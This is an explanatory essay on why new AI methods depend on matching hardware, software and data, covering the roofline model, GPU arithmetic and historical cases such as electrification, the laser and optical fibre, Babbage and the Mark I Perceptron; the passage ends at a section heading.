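# Why new AI methods depend on hardware and tools that arrive at the same time

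## Complements, neural networks and the machines that run them

The results of an artificial intelligence (AI) method depend on the equipment that runs it. The method needs chips that do its arithmetic quickly, software that spares researchers from programming each chip by hand, and usually a large stock of data. Researchers tend to choose methods that run well on the machines they have, and chip makers design machines around the methods their customers already use. It can therefore take years for a good idea to get the equipment it needs, much as lasers could not carry telephone calls over long distances until good optical fibre was available.

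Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) writes that the lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that existing machines can run, but holds back ideas that fit no current machine. Yazdanbakhsh's remedy is co-design, which means planning a method together with the chip or software it runs on. Judging how much of a method's success comes from its equipment requires a definition of this dependence from economics and some idea of why a chip can run one calculation hundreds of times faster than another.

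### Complements

Two things are complements when each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has an old method and an old chip, and a new version of each becomes available. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means better results for the same money.

| | Old chip | New chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 10 | 14 |
| New method | 8 | 40 |

A researcher who has only the old chip tests both methods, finds that the new one scores 8 to the old one's 10, and drops it. The test correctly shows that the new method is worse on that chip, even though it beats the old method by 26 points on the new chip.

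Write V(method, chip) for the score of a combination. The method and the chip are complements if

V(new, new) − V(old, new) > V(new, old) − V(old, old).

The left side is the gain from the new method with the new chip, and the right side is the gain without it. With these scores, the condition is 26 > −2. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, generalized this condition to any number of activities while trying to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single practices from Japanese firms. Their version doesn't require prices or continuously adjustable quantities, so it also covers changes that come in discrete steps, such as a new generation of chips.

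The relation is symmetric. The new chip adds 4 points to the old method and 32 to the new one, a difference of 28, and the new method's gain also differs by 28 between the two chips. The differences match because both calculations rearrange the same four numbers. Changing only the method loses 2 points, changing only the chip gains 4, and changing both gains 30. The separate changes add up to 2 points, so the other 28 come from combining them, and no calculation can divide those 28 between the inventor of the method and the chip designer.

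The order of events matters too. In the example, the new chip is worth buying for the old method alone, so somebody will buy it, and the new method may then get a second trial. If the 14 were a 9, the chip would not be worth buying for the old method. Either change alone would then make things worse, although both together would still lead to 40. Milgrom and Roberts use this case to explain that organisations abandon reforms halfway because performance drops before the last piece is in place.

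Whether two things count as complements can depend on the scale of measurement. If a new chip raised the old method's score from 10 to 20 and the new method's from 12 to 24, the new method's lead would double from 2 points to 4 but stay at 20 per cent. A reversal of rank is stronger evidence that the new method and the chip are complements. If the new method trails by 8 to 10 on the old chip but leads by 40 to 14 on the new one, the reversal remains on any scale that keeps higher scores higher.

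### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers (a vector), computes several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, which form a table (a matrix) with two rows and three columns. Computing the two sums means multiplying this matrix by the input vector, which takes six multiplications. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the brightness of pixels and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. In a language model, the input represents the text so far and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

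Training is the search for good weights. The computer runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers and calculates an error. It then works back from the last layer to the first, a procedure called backpropagation, to find how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle with new examples.

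The backward pass is also matrix multiplication. In each layer, one multiplication carries the error back to the previous layer and another computes the corrections to the weights. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. As a rule of thumb, training therefore takes 6ND FLOPs, for N weights and D tokens. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this rule to the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and get about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

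During training, examples go through the network in batches. A thousand input vectors side by side make a matrix, so each layer multiplies one matrix by another. In *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a whole network as a series of such multiplications, which is accurate enough for estimating speed. Matrix multiplication suits a certain kind of chip because the sums do not depend on one another, so thousands of circuits can work on them at once, and because each number, once fetched, is used in many sums.

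### CPUs, GPUs and the roofline rule

The general-purpose chip in every computer is the central processing unit, or CPU. It runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, runs thousands at once, each more slowly, but does much more work in total. The difference comes from how the chips use their transistors, according to the programming guide from NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs. A GPU uses a larger share for arithmetic, while a CPU uses a larger share for storing recent data nearby and controlling the order of instructions. Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes, which requires repeating the same small calculation for every point of an image.

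NVIDIA now sells both kinds of chip as a set. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, its Vera CPU has 88 cores meant for "sequential, branch-heavy work", meaning programs whose next step depends on the last result. NVIDIA's account of the Rubin architecture lists 224 multiprocessors and 896 Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, for the Rubin GPU beside it. The pair is in wide use. In November 2026, Shilov reported that Vera Rubin had generated $20 billion in a single quarter (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

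Arithmetic circuits can work only on numbers that have reached them, and most of a network's weights sit in separate memory chips. Moving them is expensive. Patel and Singh put the energy for fetching 64 bits from outside memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Those values come from an older manufacturing process, but the gap has persisted. A program's speed therefore depends on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it fetches. This ratio, in FLOPs per byte, is its arithmetic intensity, and the roofline rule turns it into a speed limit:

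attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between memory and the arithmetic units. A program's maximum speed rises in proportion to its intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved, until it reaches the chip's peak speed. This happens when intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. A program with lower intensity is memory-bound and leaves part of the chip idle, while one with higher intensity is compute-bound, which means the arithmetic units limit its speed.

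NVIDIA's datasheet for the Vera Rubin platform (June 2026) lists one Rubin GPU with a peak of 4 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, with 16-bit numbers, and a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. Dividing 4,000 teraflops by 22 terabytes per second puts the corner at about 182 FLOPs per byte.

Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² entries, each requiring about n multiplications and n additions, for a total of about 2n³ FLOPs. Each 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 2n² = 6n² bytes. The intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOPs per byte, so it grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes only about 2n² FLOPs, but the matrix alone occupies 2n² bytes. The intensity is about 1 at any size, because each weight read from memory is used for only one multiplication and one addition.

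For comparison, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) applies the rule to a CPU using round figures of 1 teraflop (10¹² FLOPs) per second and 50 gigabytes per second, so the corner is at 20 FLOPs per byte. The table shows the limits for both chips, with the share of peak speed in brackets.

| Operation | FLOPs per byte | Rubin GPU, teraflops | Illustrative CPU, teraflops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
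| Matrix × matrix, n = 8,192 | 2,731 | 4,000 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Matrix × matrix, n = 256 | 85 | 1,877 (47%) | 1 (100%) |
| Matrix × vector, n = 8,192 | 1 | 22 (0.55%) | 0.05 (5%) |

So the GPU wastes more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic on the matrix-vector product, and is still far faster at it than the CPU. What differs is the size of the improvement. Moving from this CPU to the GPU speeds up large matrix products 4,000 times and matrix-vector products 440 times. If two methods took equally long on the CPU, one built on the first operation and one on the second, the first would be nine times as fast as the second on the GPU. Large matrix multiplication and the GPU are complements in the exact sense of the inequality above. (The CPU is a modest one. Vera's memory moves up to 1.2 terabytes per second, 24 times as much, so a comparison within NVIDIA's own range would show smaller multiples.)

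The datasheet is labelled "preliminary", and NVIDIA's product page lists 19.2 terabytes per second for the same GPU without explaining the difference. Using that figure moves the corner to 208 and lowers the matrix-vector share to 0.48 per cent, which makes no substantial difference. Chips also usually run slower than their stated peak. How To Scale Your Model reports that NVIDIA's earlier H100 and B200 chips usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of it. It also warns against figures that assume sparsity, meaning that half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 petaflops for Rubin assumes sparsity and applies to 4-bit numbers.

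The 4-bit format shows how much a chip designer's choices can favor some methods over others. Without the sparsity assumption, Rubin reaches 35 petaflops in 4-bit training arithmetic, nearly nine times its 16-bit speed, over the same memory connection. A method must therefore do about 1,600 FLOPs per byte moved from memory to reach the full 4-bit speed. Methods that tolerate very low precision and do a great deal of arithmetic per byte gain most from such a chip, while those that need higher precision get none of the extra speed.

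Even chips from one maker can differ widely. *GQLA* (2026) compares two NVIDIA GPUs, the H800 and the export-restricted H20-3e, which has about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. The point at which arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit is about 295 FLOPs per byte on the H800 and 31 on the H20-3e. A calculation tuned to run near 295 is therefore limited by arithmetic on the H20-3e and leaves much of its bandwidth unused.

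In ordinary use, arithmetic limits a language model's speed while it reads a prompt, and memory limits it while it writes. The model reads all the prompt's tokens together, multiplying matrices by matrices, but writes one token at a time, multiplying matrices by vectors. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time per written token as the bytes of weights and stored context divided by the memory bandwidth. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so on Rubin each token needs at least 0.73 milliseconds, before counting the stored context, while the arithmetic would take 0.004 milliseconds.

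The usual fix is to process more tokens at once. How To Scale Your Model shows that the intensity of a layer with large matrices roughly equals the number of tokens that go through it together, so about 180 tokens are enough to keep Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic busy. Training handles thousands of tokens at a time, well above that number. A service writing answers can process more tokens at once by serving many users together, but this only partly helps because each conversation has its own stored context. Patel and Singh point out that reading this context back stays memory-bound however many users there are.

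Counting FLOPs is therefore a poor way to predict speed. Patel and Singh give the example of methods that skip multiplications in an irregular pattern. In theory, these can save more work than methods that skip in a regular pattern, but general-purpose chips handle the scattered memory accesses poorly, so much of the saving is lost. Timings of such a method on a GPU depend as much on the GPU as on the method.

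### Steps that have to wait

Thousands of arithmetic units help only if there are thousands of operations to do at once. When each step needs the result of the one before, which is called sequential dependence, the extra units sit idle. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state, so it cannot begin the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. A Transformer, the design used in most current language models, processes all positions at once during training.

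Sankaralingam, Shavlik and Wright (2020), in *AI's Impact on Hardware*, sorted neural-network workloads by how regular their calculations were and how many could run in parallel. Image recognition involved millions of small, identical calculations that could run side by side. The chained steps of an LSTM, the best-known recurrent network, were regular but allowed little parallel work. Networks that operate on graphs, such as maps of who knows whom, were irregular. The three worked at SimpleMachines, a start-up promoting a rival chip, and thought that more flexible hardware was well placed to overtake GPUs in the coming years. Six years later, GPUs still account for roughly 80 per cent of revenue from AI accelerators (chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic), according to Patel and Singh. One possible reason is that researchers moved towards the methods GPUs already ran well.

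Amdahl's law gives the cost of the steps that have to wait. If a fraction p of the running time can go s times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Reinforcement learning of language models is a realistic example. The model writes attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that writing the attempts, token by token, took nearly 70 per cent of the total time on average, while the remaining steps were easier to run in parallel. If extra arithmetic units made those remaining steps ten times faster, the whole job would run 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times as fast. With infinitely many units, it would run at most 1.43 times as fast.

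Faster memory would do more. According to NVIDIA, Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell. If writing sped up by that full factor and nothing else changed, the job would run 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/2.8), or about 1.8 times as fast. This is a simplification, since real systems write many attempts at once and have to wait for the slowest, but it shows why improving one part of a chip can do little for a method that is limited by another part.

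Chip designers face the same law within a single calculation. Language models repeatedly use a function called softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions. Softmax requires exponentials, which Tensor Cores do not compute. According to NVIDIA's account of Rubin, softmax can become the bottleneck once matrix multiplication gets faster. To speed up this one function in language models, NVIDIA designed Rubin to compute 16-bit exponentials at four times Blackwell's rate.

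### Kernels, frameworks and data

The roofline is an upper limit, and a carelessly written program will fall far short of it. The n/3 in the matrix calculation holds only if each number crosses from memory once. Large matrices do not fit in the fast memory on the chip, so the program has to cut them into blocks and fetch some numbers repeatedly. If it fetches every block from main memory each time it needs one, square blocks 128 numbers wide reduce the intensity to 64 FLOPs per byte, according to a formula in How To Scale Your Model. On Rubin that would limit even the largest multiplication to 35 per cent of peak. Blocks 512 numbers wide would raise the limit back to full speed, provided they fit in the fast memory.

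Kernel writers make such choices. A kernel is a small program, tuned to one type of chip, that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication. NVIDIA supplies libraries of kernels for its own GPUs and advises programmers to use these before writing their own. Most researchers never see a kernel because they work in a framework, such as PyTorch, where a layer takes a line or two of code. The framework picks a kernel for each operation and derives the backward pass automatically. An operation that has a good kernel is therefore easy to try. If an operation has none, a researcher must either assemble it from existing pieces, which adds many memory accesses, or learn to program the chip. Kernels and frameworks are complements to a method just as chips are, and a new method that lacks them can compare badly with others even on a chip that would suit it.

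Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes a current mismatch between a model and a chip. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B divides part of its calculation into pieces 64 numbers wide, a common choice for GPUs. The matrix units of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, work on grids of 256 by 256, so the pieces fill a quarter of the width and zeros fill the rest. The model therefore runs slowly on TPUs, and a buyer who tested them with this model alone might conclude that the chips are poor. Expert programmers can write kernels that pack the grid better, but the model still performs better on GPUs. Changing the width would fix the mismatch, but the existing weights would no longer work and the model would have to be trained again. Google sells TPUs and so has an interest in this explanation, but it follows from the sizes of the pieces and the grid, and a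 GPU would be at the same disadvantage if tested with a model shaped for TPUs.

Data is also a complement. Under the 6ND rule, extra computing power can go into more weights or more tokens. In Patel and Singh's figures, Meta trained two models with 70 billion weights each, Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so Llama 3 took 7.5 times the computation. A single Rubin GPU running at its 16-bit peak would need almost 7 years to train Llama 2 and 50 years to train Llama 3. Without large numbers of fast chips, Meta could have made little use of the additional 13 trillion tokens. Computing power also depends on data, because a large network that sees the same few examples repeatedly starts to memorise them, and more computation then improves it little. The 6ND rule only counts operations, so finding out how much a model improves with more data takes experiments.

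When chip makers advertise new systems, they assume that customers will have enough training data. NVIDIA projects that a Vera Rubin system can train a model with 10 trillion weights in a month using a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation. The projection assumes that the customer can find 100 trillion tokens of training data, nearly seven times what Llama 3 used.

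## How economists and historians explained inventions that wait for others

A company that sells a machine on the assumption that buyers will find the data for it is taking a risk. Economic historians had studied many similar risks before anyone trained a large language model, and in many of those cases a working invention had to wait for something else. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why people so often misjudge an invention's future even after engineers have shown that it works.

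### The laser and the optical fibre

Rosenberg's main example comes from Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, where patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his laser research, recalled them explaining that light waves had "never been of any importance to communications". Rosenberg argues that the lawyers had no sense of fibre optics and so could not picture the two technologies together. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, and its first important use was in instruments for looking inside the body, but it could not yet meet the demands of telephone transmission. An otherwise excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published in 1981, left out optical fibre.

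The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre cable, laid in 1988, carried 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. Older kinds of cable were improving too, so some increase would have come without lasers. But lasers were of no particular use for telephone transmission without good fibre, and Rosenberg credits the change to the combination of the two.

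Rosenberg describes how invention A may have little effect until invention B exists, and how the arrival of A can prompt people to look for B. How long the search takes varies widely. Dynamos made electricity cheaper from the early 1880s, and an industry using it to make aluminium and other materials grew up almost at once. The electric motor, which eventually mattered far more, took much longer to develop. Economists use the term "induced innovation" when inventors turn towards whatever has become cheap or plentiful, as the designers of language models later did with parallel computing.

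### Why uses are hard to foresee

New inventions are usually primitive at first. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr, then president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was not far wrong about computers like ENIAC. But Watson failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Those improvements depended on transistors, which nobody had yet put into a computer.

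Scientists can make the same mistake about their own field. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

People tend to see a new technology as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railways as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was too difficult to dig. Alexander Graham Bell called his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places that wires could not reach, like ships, and did not foresee broadcasting. People put other technologies to uses far from their original purpose. British inventors built the steam engine to pump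 water out of mines, and it later drove textile mills, railways, ships and eventually electric generators.

Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" describes this situation better than "uncertainty", because decision-makers lacked even roughly informative probabilities. He is also unsure whether existing complements force a new invention into the current system or provide what a new system needs. The first possibility is close to what Hooker later called the hardware lottery. Established technologies also improve when a rival appears, so a new invention has to outperform a better version of the old technology than its inventor had in mind. Some of the greatest advances in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the introduction of iron steamships, and included machinery that cut crews by two-thirds.

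Rosenberg admits that all this evidence is anecdotal. Luc Soete, an economist at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands who replied to the paper at the same conference, suspected that historians take an interest in certain inventions because their effects were surprising. If so, these examples can't be used to estimate how common such surprises are. Soete also thought that the uncertainty differs between fields. Drug research involves a lot of trial and error, while each generation of computer chips follows fairly directly from the engineering of the last. If he is right, the speed of future chips should be easier to predict than the methods people will run on them.

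### From dynamos to electric factories

Electrification is the case of such waiting that economic historians have studied most closely. Edison opened central stations for electric lighting in 1881. According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, electric motors still made up less than half a per cent of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s. The electrified share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and passed 50 per cent only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity also surged in that decade, roughly 40 years after the first dynamos.

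Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what factory owners did in the meantime. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. From the 1890s, some owners split their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, owners gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

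Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy accounted for only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even the larger saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent. The bigger gains came from rearranging the work. With a motor on each machine, owners could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. At an engineering meeting in 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These figures may well be too high, because the manufacturers were satisfied customers and people who sold electrical equipment took part in the discussion. But even a rise of 2 to 3 per cent would be worth more than the coal saving.

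Motors and the new factory layout were therefore complements as defined by the earlier inequality. A motor in the old layout saved a little fuel, and the new layout was impossible while shafts drove the machines.

Ignorance explains less of this delay than Rosenberg's other examples might suggest. Devine reports that by 1904 most observers already expected individual motors to take over for nearly all large tools. Expense was one obstacle. A motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, while a group of machines rarely needs full power all at once, so individual motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a group motor. Owners were also reluctant to discard usable factories. Rosenberg, citing work by David, notes that the first adopters were mainly new industries building their first plants.

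Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested this account with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, of which 5 per cent used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926. Damron compared each mill with itself at different dates, so that lasting differences in how well mills were run would not be mistaken for effects of electricity, and found that mills increased their output and productivity when they electrified. This method cannot fully rule out that owners electrified when they already expected business to improve. Damron also found no sign that the gains came from running night shifts or making better products, two benefits that earlier writers had proposed.

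The same records suggest that electrification at the other mills depended on power lines and access to finance as much as on any missing invention. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres, since the grid did not yet reach further. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Steam-powered mills switched more often than water-powered ones, whose owners had sunk money into their sites.

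More recent work has also questioned how long factories took to benefit once they had power. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared American counties and industries between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants and how much energy each industry needed. They found that labour productivity rose quickly after electrification and stayed higher. This is consistent with a 40-year delay if electricity spread slowly but raised productivity soon after it arrived. In that case, factories spent most of the 40 years waiting for power lines, for money and for old buildings to wear out, and Rosenberg's "decades of experimentation and learning" would explain less of the delay.

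The studies that Damron reviews credit electricity with only a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the surge. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023), is more sceptical. He points out that productivity grew across many sectors and gives more of the credit to America's tolerance of creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and products by new ones.

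David told the story of the dynamo to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David replied that large transitions take decades. Soete was unconvinced, because the price of computing had fallen faster than the price of electricity had, and cheaper technology ought to spread faster. David's own figures give Soete some support. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 per cent of mechanical power in manufacturing, while computers went through the same range, on a different measure, in 18 years. David objects that the two measures are not comparable because the one for computers includes improvements in quality. Either way, the figure of 40 years comes from one technology in one country, and there is little reason to expect other transitions to take the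 same time.

### General purpose technologies

Electricity and computers are standard examples of what economists call general purpose technologies. Bresnahan (2012) defines these in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* as technologies that are widely used, keep improving, and make further inventions possible in the industries that apply them. He had developed the idea in a 1995 paper with Manuel Trajtenberg. In their model, one industry produces the general technology and many others build applications on it. A better chip makes new software more valuable, and better software enlarges the market for chips. Each side bears the full cost of its own improvements but receives only part of the benefit, so it stops making them too early. The other side then has a weaker technology or a smaller market, and invests less as well.

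The 2012 paper adds a further difficulty, which is that the two sides may not know about each other. Suppose that invention A costs r to develop and is worth V(A) by itself. If somebody also develops invention B, the combination creates an extra value V(A,B), of which A's inventor receives a share λ. The inventor puts the chance of finding a suitable B at k. The expected profit from A is then

V(A) − r + λ × k × V(A,B).

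In another made-up example, invention A costs 10 to make and is worth 6 alone. Combining it with B adds 20, which the two inventors split equally. If A's inventor is certain that B will be made, the expected profit is 6 − 10 + 10 = 6. If the inventor thinks B has only a 30 per cent chance, the expected profit is 6 − 10 + 3 = −1, and the inventor doesn't make A. If B's inventor has the same costs, returns and doubts, neither goes ahead, although the two inventions together would cost 20 and be worth 32. Each inventor needs to believe that the other invention has more than a 40 per cent chance of being made.

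If somebody brings B to market anyway, inventors can examine it, and their estimate of k might rise to 80 per cent, giving A an expected profit of 4. So one invention can make another worth developing simply by being on sale where people can see it.

The sharing problem remains even when the inventors face no uncertainty. Suppose B already exists and A would cost 17 to develop. A would add 26 in value, but its inventor would receive only 16 and so would not develop it. Patents, contracts or a merger may change how the inventors split the value, but they cannot negotiate until they know of each other. Bresnahan adds that even if they meet, talks may fail because a pair of inventions that nobody has made is too hypothetical to discuss in useful detail.

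An inventor could escape the deadlock by building a general technology on the guess that users will follow. Bresnahan finds this rare in the history of office automation, because the inventor has to know a lot about what many industries want. More often, someone sells a narrower product that pays for itself, and others later find new uses for it. The steam engine fits this pattern, since mine owners needed a pump regardless of what else the engine might later do. The unplanned uses that make inventions hard to predict are therefore also one of the main ways inventions get past the wait for complements.

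The first product to succeed shapes what later inventors have to work with, even if it is far from the best design for them. David's example is the dedicated word processor, which offices bought in the 1970s and personal computers displaced in the mid-1980s. Personal computers were more flexible, and the all-purpose software sold with them made programs for specific tasks seem unnecessary. David thinks this shift cut off a family of workable systems that might have done more for productivity. He does not call the outcome a mistake, because nobody has the figures to judge it.

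### Inventions that could have come earlier

If missing complements are the usual reason for delay, most inventions should appear fairly soon after the last necessary piece. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes on the history of technology, checked this for 166 inventions by having Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, estimate when each first became feasible. For 64 per cent of them, the estimated date was within 50 years of the actual date.

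In the Marginal Revolution post *Ideas Behind Their Time*, the economist Alex Tabarrok finds it reassuring that people seem to invent most useful technologies quite quickly once they can. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so an aeroplane became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew about 15 years later.

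The study covers many more than a few memorable cases, and Potter has published the prompt and Claude's full answer for every invention, so specialists can check them. The dates are still judgements. Claude learned its history from books and articles by people who already knew when each invention arrived and were often trying to explain why. Those explanations tend to credit a recent breakthrough with making the invention possible, which would make the gaps look short. A second language model trained on much the same books would probably give similar dates, so it would be better to test Claude's dates by asking historians for their own on a sample of the inventions.

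The list also has a selection problem, similar to the one Soete saw in Rosenberg's examples. It contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out ideas that have been feasible for a century but that nobody has tried, and good ideas that people dropped after a poor first trial. The 64 per cent therefore measures only how promptly a society found the ideas on the list, not how many workable ideas it finds.

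The 50-year window also means different things in different periods. Jason Crawford, in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress), measures the delay from when an invention is both technically possible and can be sold at a price people will pay. He considers a delay of many years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. By Potter's measure, a computing idea that was feasible in 1970 and succeeded in 2019 would count as roughly on time, though few people working in computing would agree.

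Tabarrok calls inventions that came later than they could have "ideas behind their time". In Potter's results, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came quite late. The stethoscope's delay is especially puzzling because a plain wooden tube can serve as one. One possible explanation is that a doctor must also know which sounds go with which diseases. Rosenberg describes a similar delay with modern scanners, where doctors often needed years of research before they could interpret the new images reliably.

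But if knowledge of that kind counts as a complement, it is hard to find an invention that had all its complements and still came late. Crawford's model has the same weakness. It allows for the amount of research, how quickly researchers communicate, the size of the market and social taboos, and he says he cannot immediately think of a gap it fails to explain. A theory with that many allowances needs somebody to name the missing piece before the invention arrives, as the engineers of 1904 did with individual motors, because it is much easier to name one afterwards.

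Closer research can strengthen or weaken the case that an invention had to wait for another. Crawford used to wonder why navies didn't adopt a system of flag signals before the late 1700s, but then he learned that crews first needed telescopes on board to read the flags at a distance. In the case of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician, the evidence has weakened the usual explanation of the delay.

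Babbage designed two kinds of mechanical calculator but completed neither. The Difference Engine was meant to produce mathematical tables by repeated addition. For instance, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and those gaps grow by 2 each time, so a machine that can only add can produce a table of squares. The Analytical Engine would have been programmable, like a modern computer.

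Many writers blamed Babbage's failure to complete his Difference Engine on Victorian workshops, which they said could not cut the parts precisely enough. London's Science Museum later built a Difference Engine from his plans, and it worked. His defenders add that workshops of his day could have met the tolerances he needed. This is a strong argument that the parts could have been made, but a weaker one that they were affordable. A craftsman who could make one accurate wheel could not necessarily make thousands at a cost anyone would pay, and the museum had modern tools. Demand was also doubtful, because existing mathematical tables may have been accurate enough that removing their last errors would not have justified the expense. The most likely obstacles were money and the management of the project.

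The museum's success doesn't show that Babbage could have built a practical Analytical Engine, whose design he never finished. A century later, engineers could build programmable calculators from electrical relays, but these were too slow for much practical work. ENIAC's vacuum tubes let it multiply more than 2,000 times as fast as the relay machine that IBM had built for Harvard shortly before. Even with perfectly cut gears, the Analytical Engine would probably have been slower than either machine, so it needed a fast electronic switch, which nobody could have supplied in Babbage's lifetime.

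## Neural networks and symbolic AI before cheap parallel chips, 1958 to 2003

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, had the electrical parts that Babbage lacked, and his group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory used them to build a neural network as a physical machine. For the next four decades, neural networks competed for money and researchers with symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligent behaviour from written facts and rules of logic. Engineers built special computers for both approaches, but ordinary computers replaced nearly all of these machines.

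### A network made of motors

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. Wires connected the sensors in an effectively random pattern to 512 association units, each of which switched on when the sum of its inputs passed a threshold. These fed up to eight response units, whose zeros and ones were the machine's answer. Training changed only the weights of the connections between association and response units. Each weight was the position of a potentiometer, a rotating control like a volume knob, turned by a small electric motor.

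To correct a mistake, the operator flipped a switch beside each wrong response, and current ran to the motors of the active association units, which turned knobs until the answer changed. At full voltage, a complete turn of a knob would have taken 16 minutes. Answers could change sooner because the response units reacted to a few thousandths of a volt. Clearing the memory before a new experiment took about 20 minutes.

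*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the perceptron machine to 1958 and lists it among early single-use computers. The date fits the publicity better than the hardware. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a New York Times headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", but the demonstration that month was a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. The manual for the finished machine, the Mark I, is from February 1960. "Single-use" also somewhat understates what the machine could do, since operators could rewire it through plugboards to try many different perceptrons, although all of them had only one layer of adjustable weights.

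Yann LeCun, who later designed neural networks at Bell Labs, thinks that slow multiplication held back better networks for decades. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) points out that neurons with only two states need no multiplication, because a weighted sum of zeros and ones is just a sum of some of the weights. Backpropagation does not work with such neurons because it needs outputs that vary smoothly, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. LeCun estimates that smooth neurons became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second, in the late 1980s. Interest had also faded because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, a book of proofs about what single-layer networks could not compute.

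### Machines for Lisp and logic

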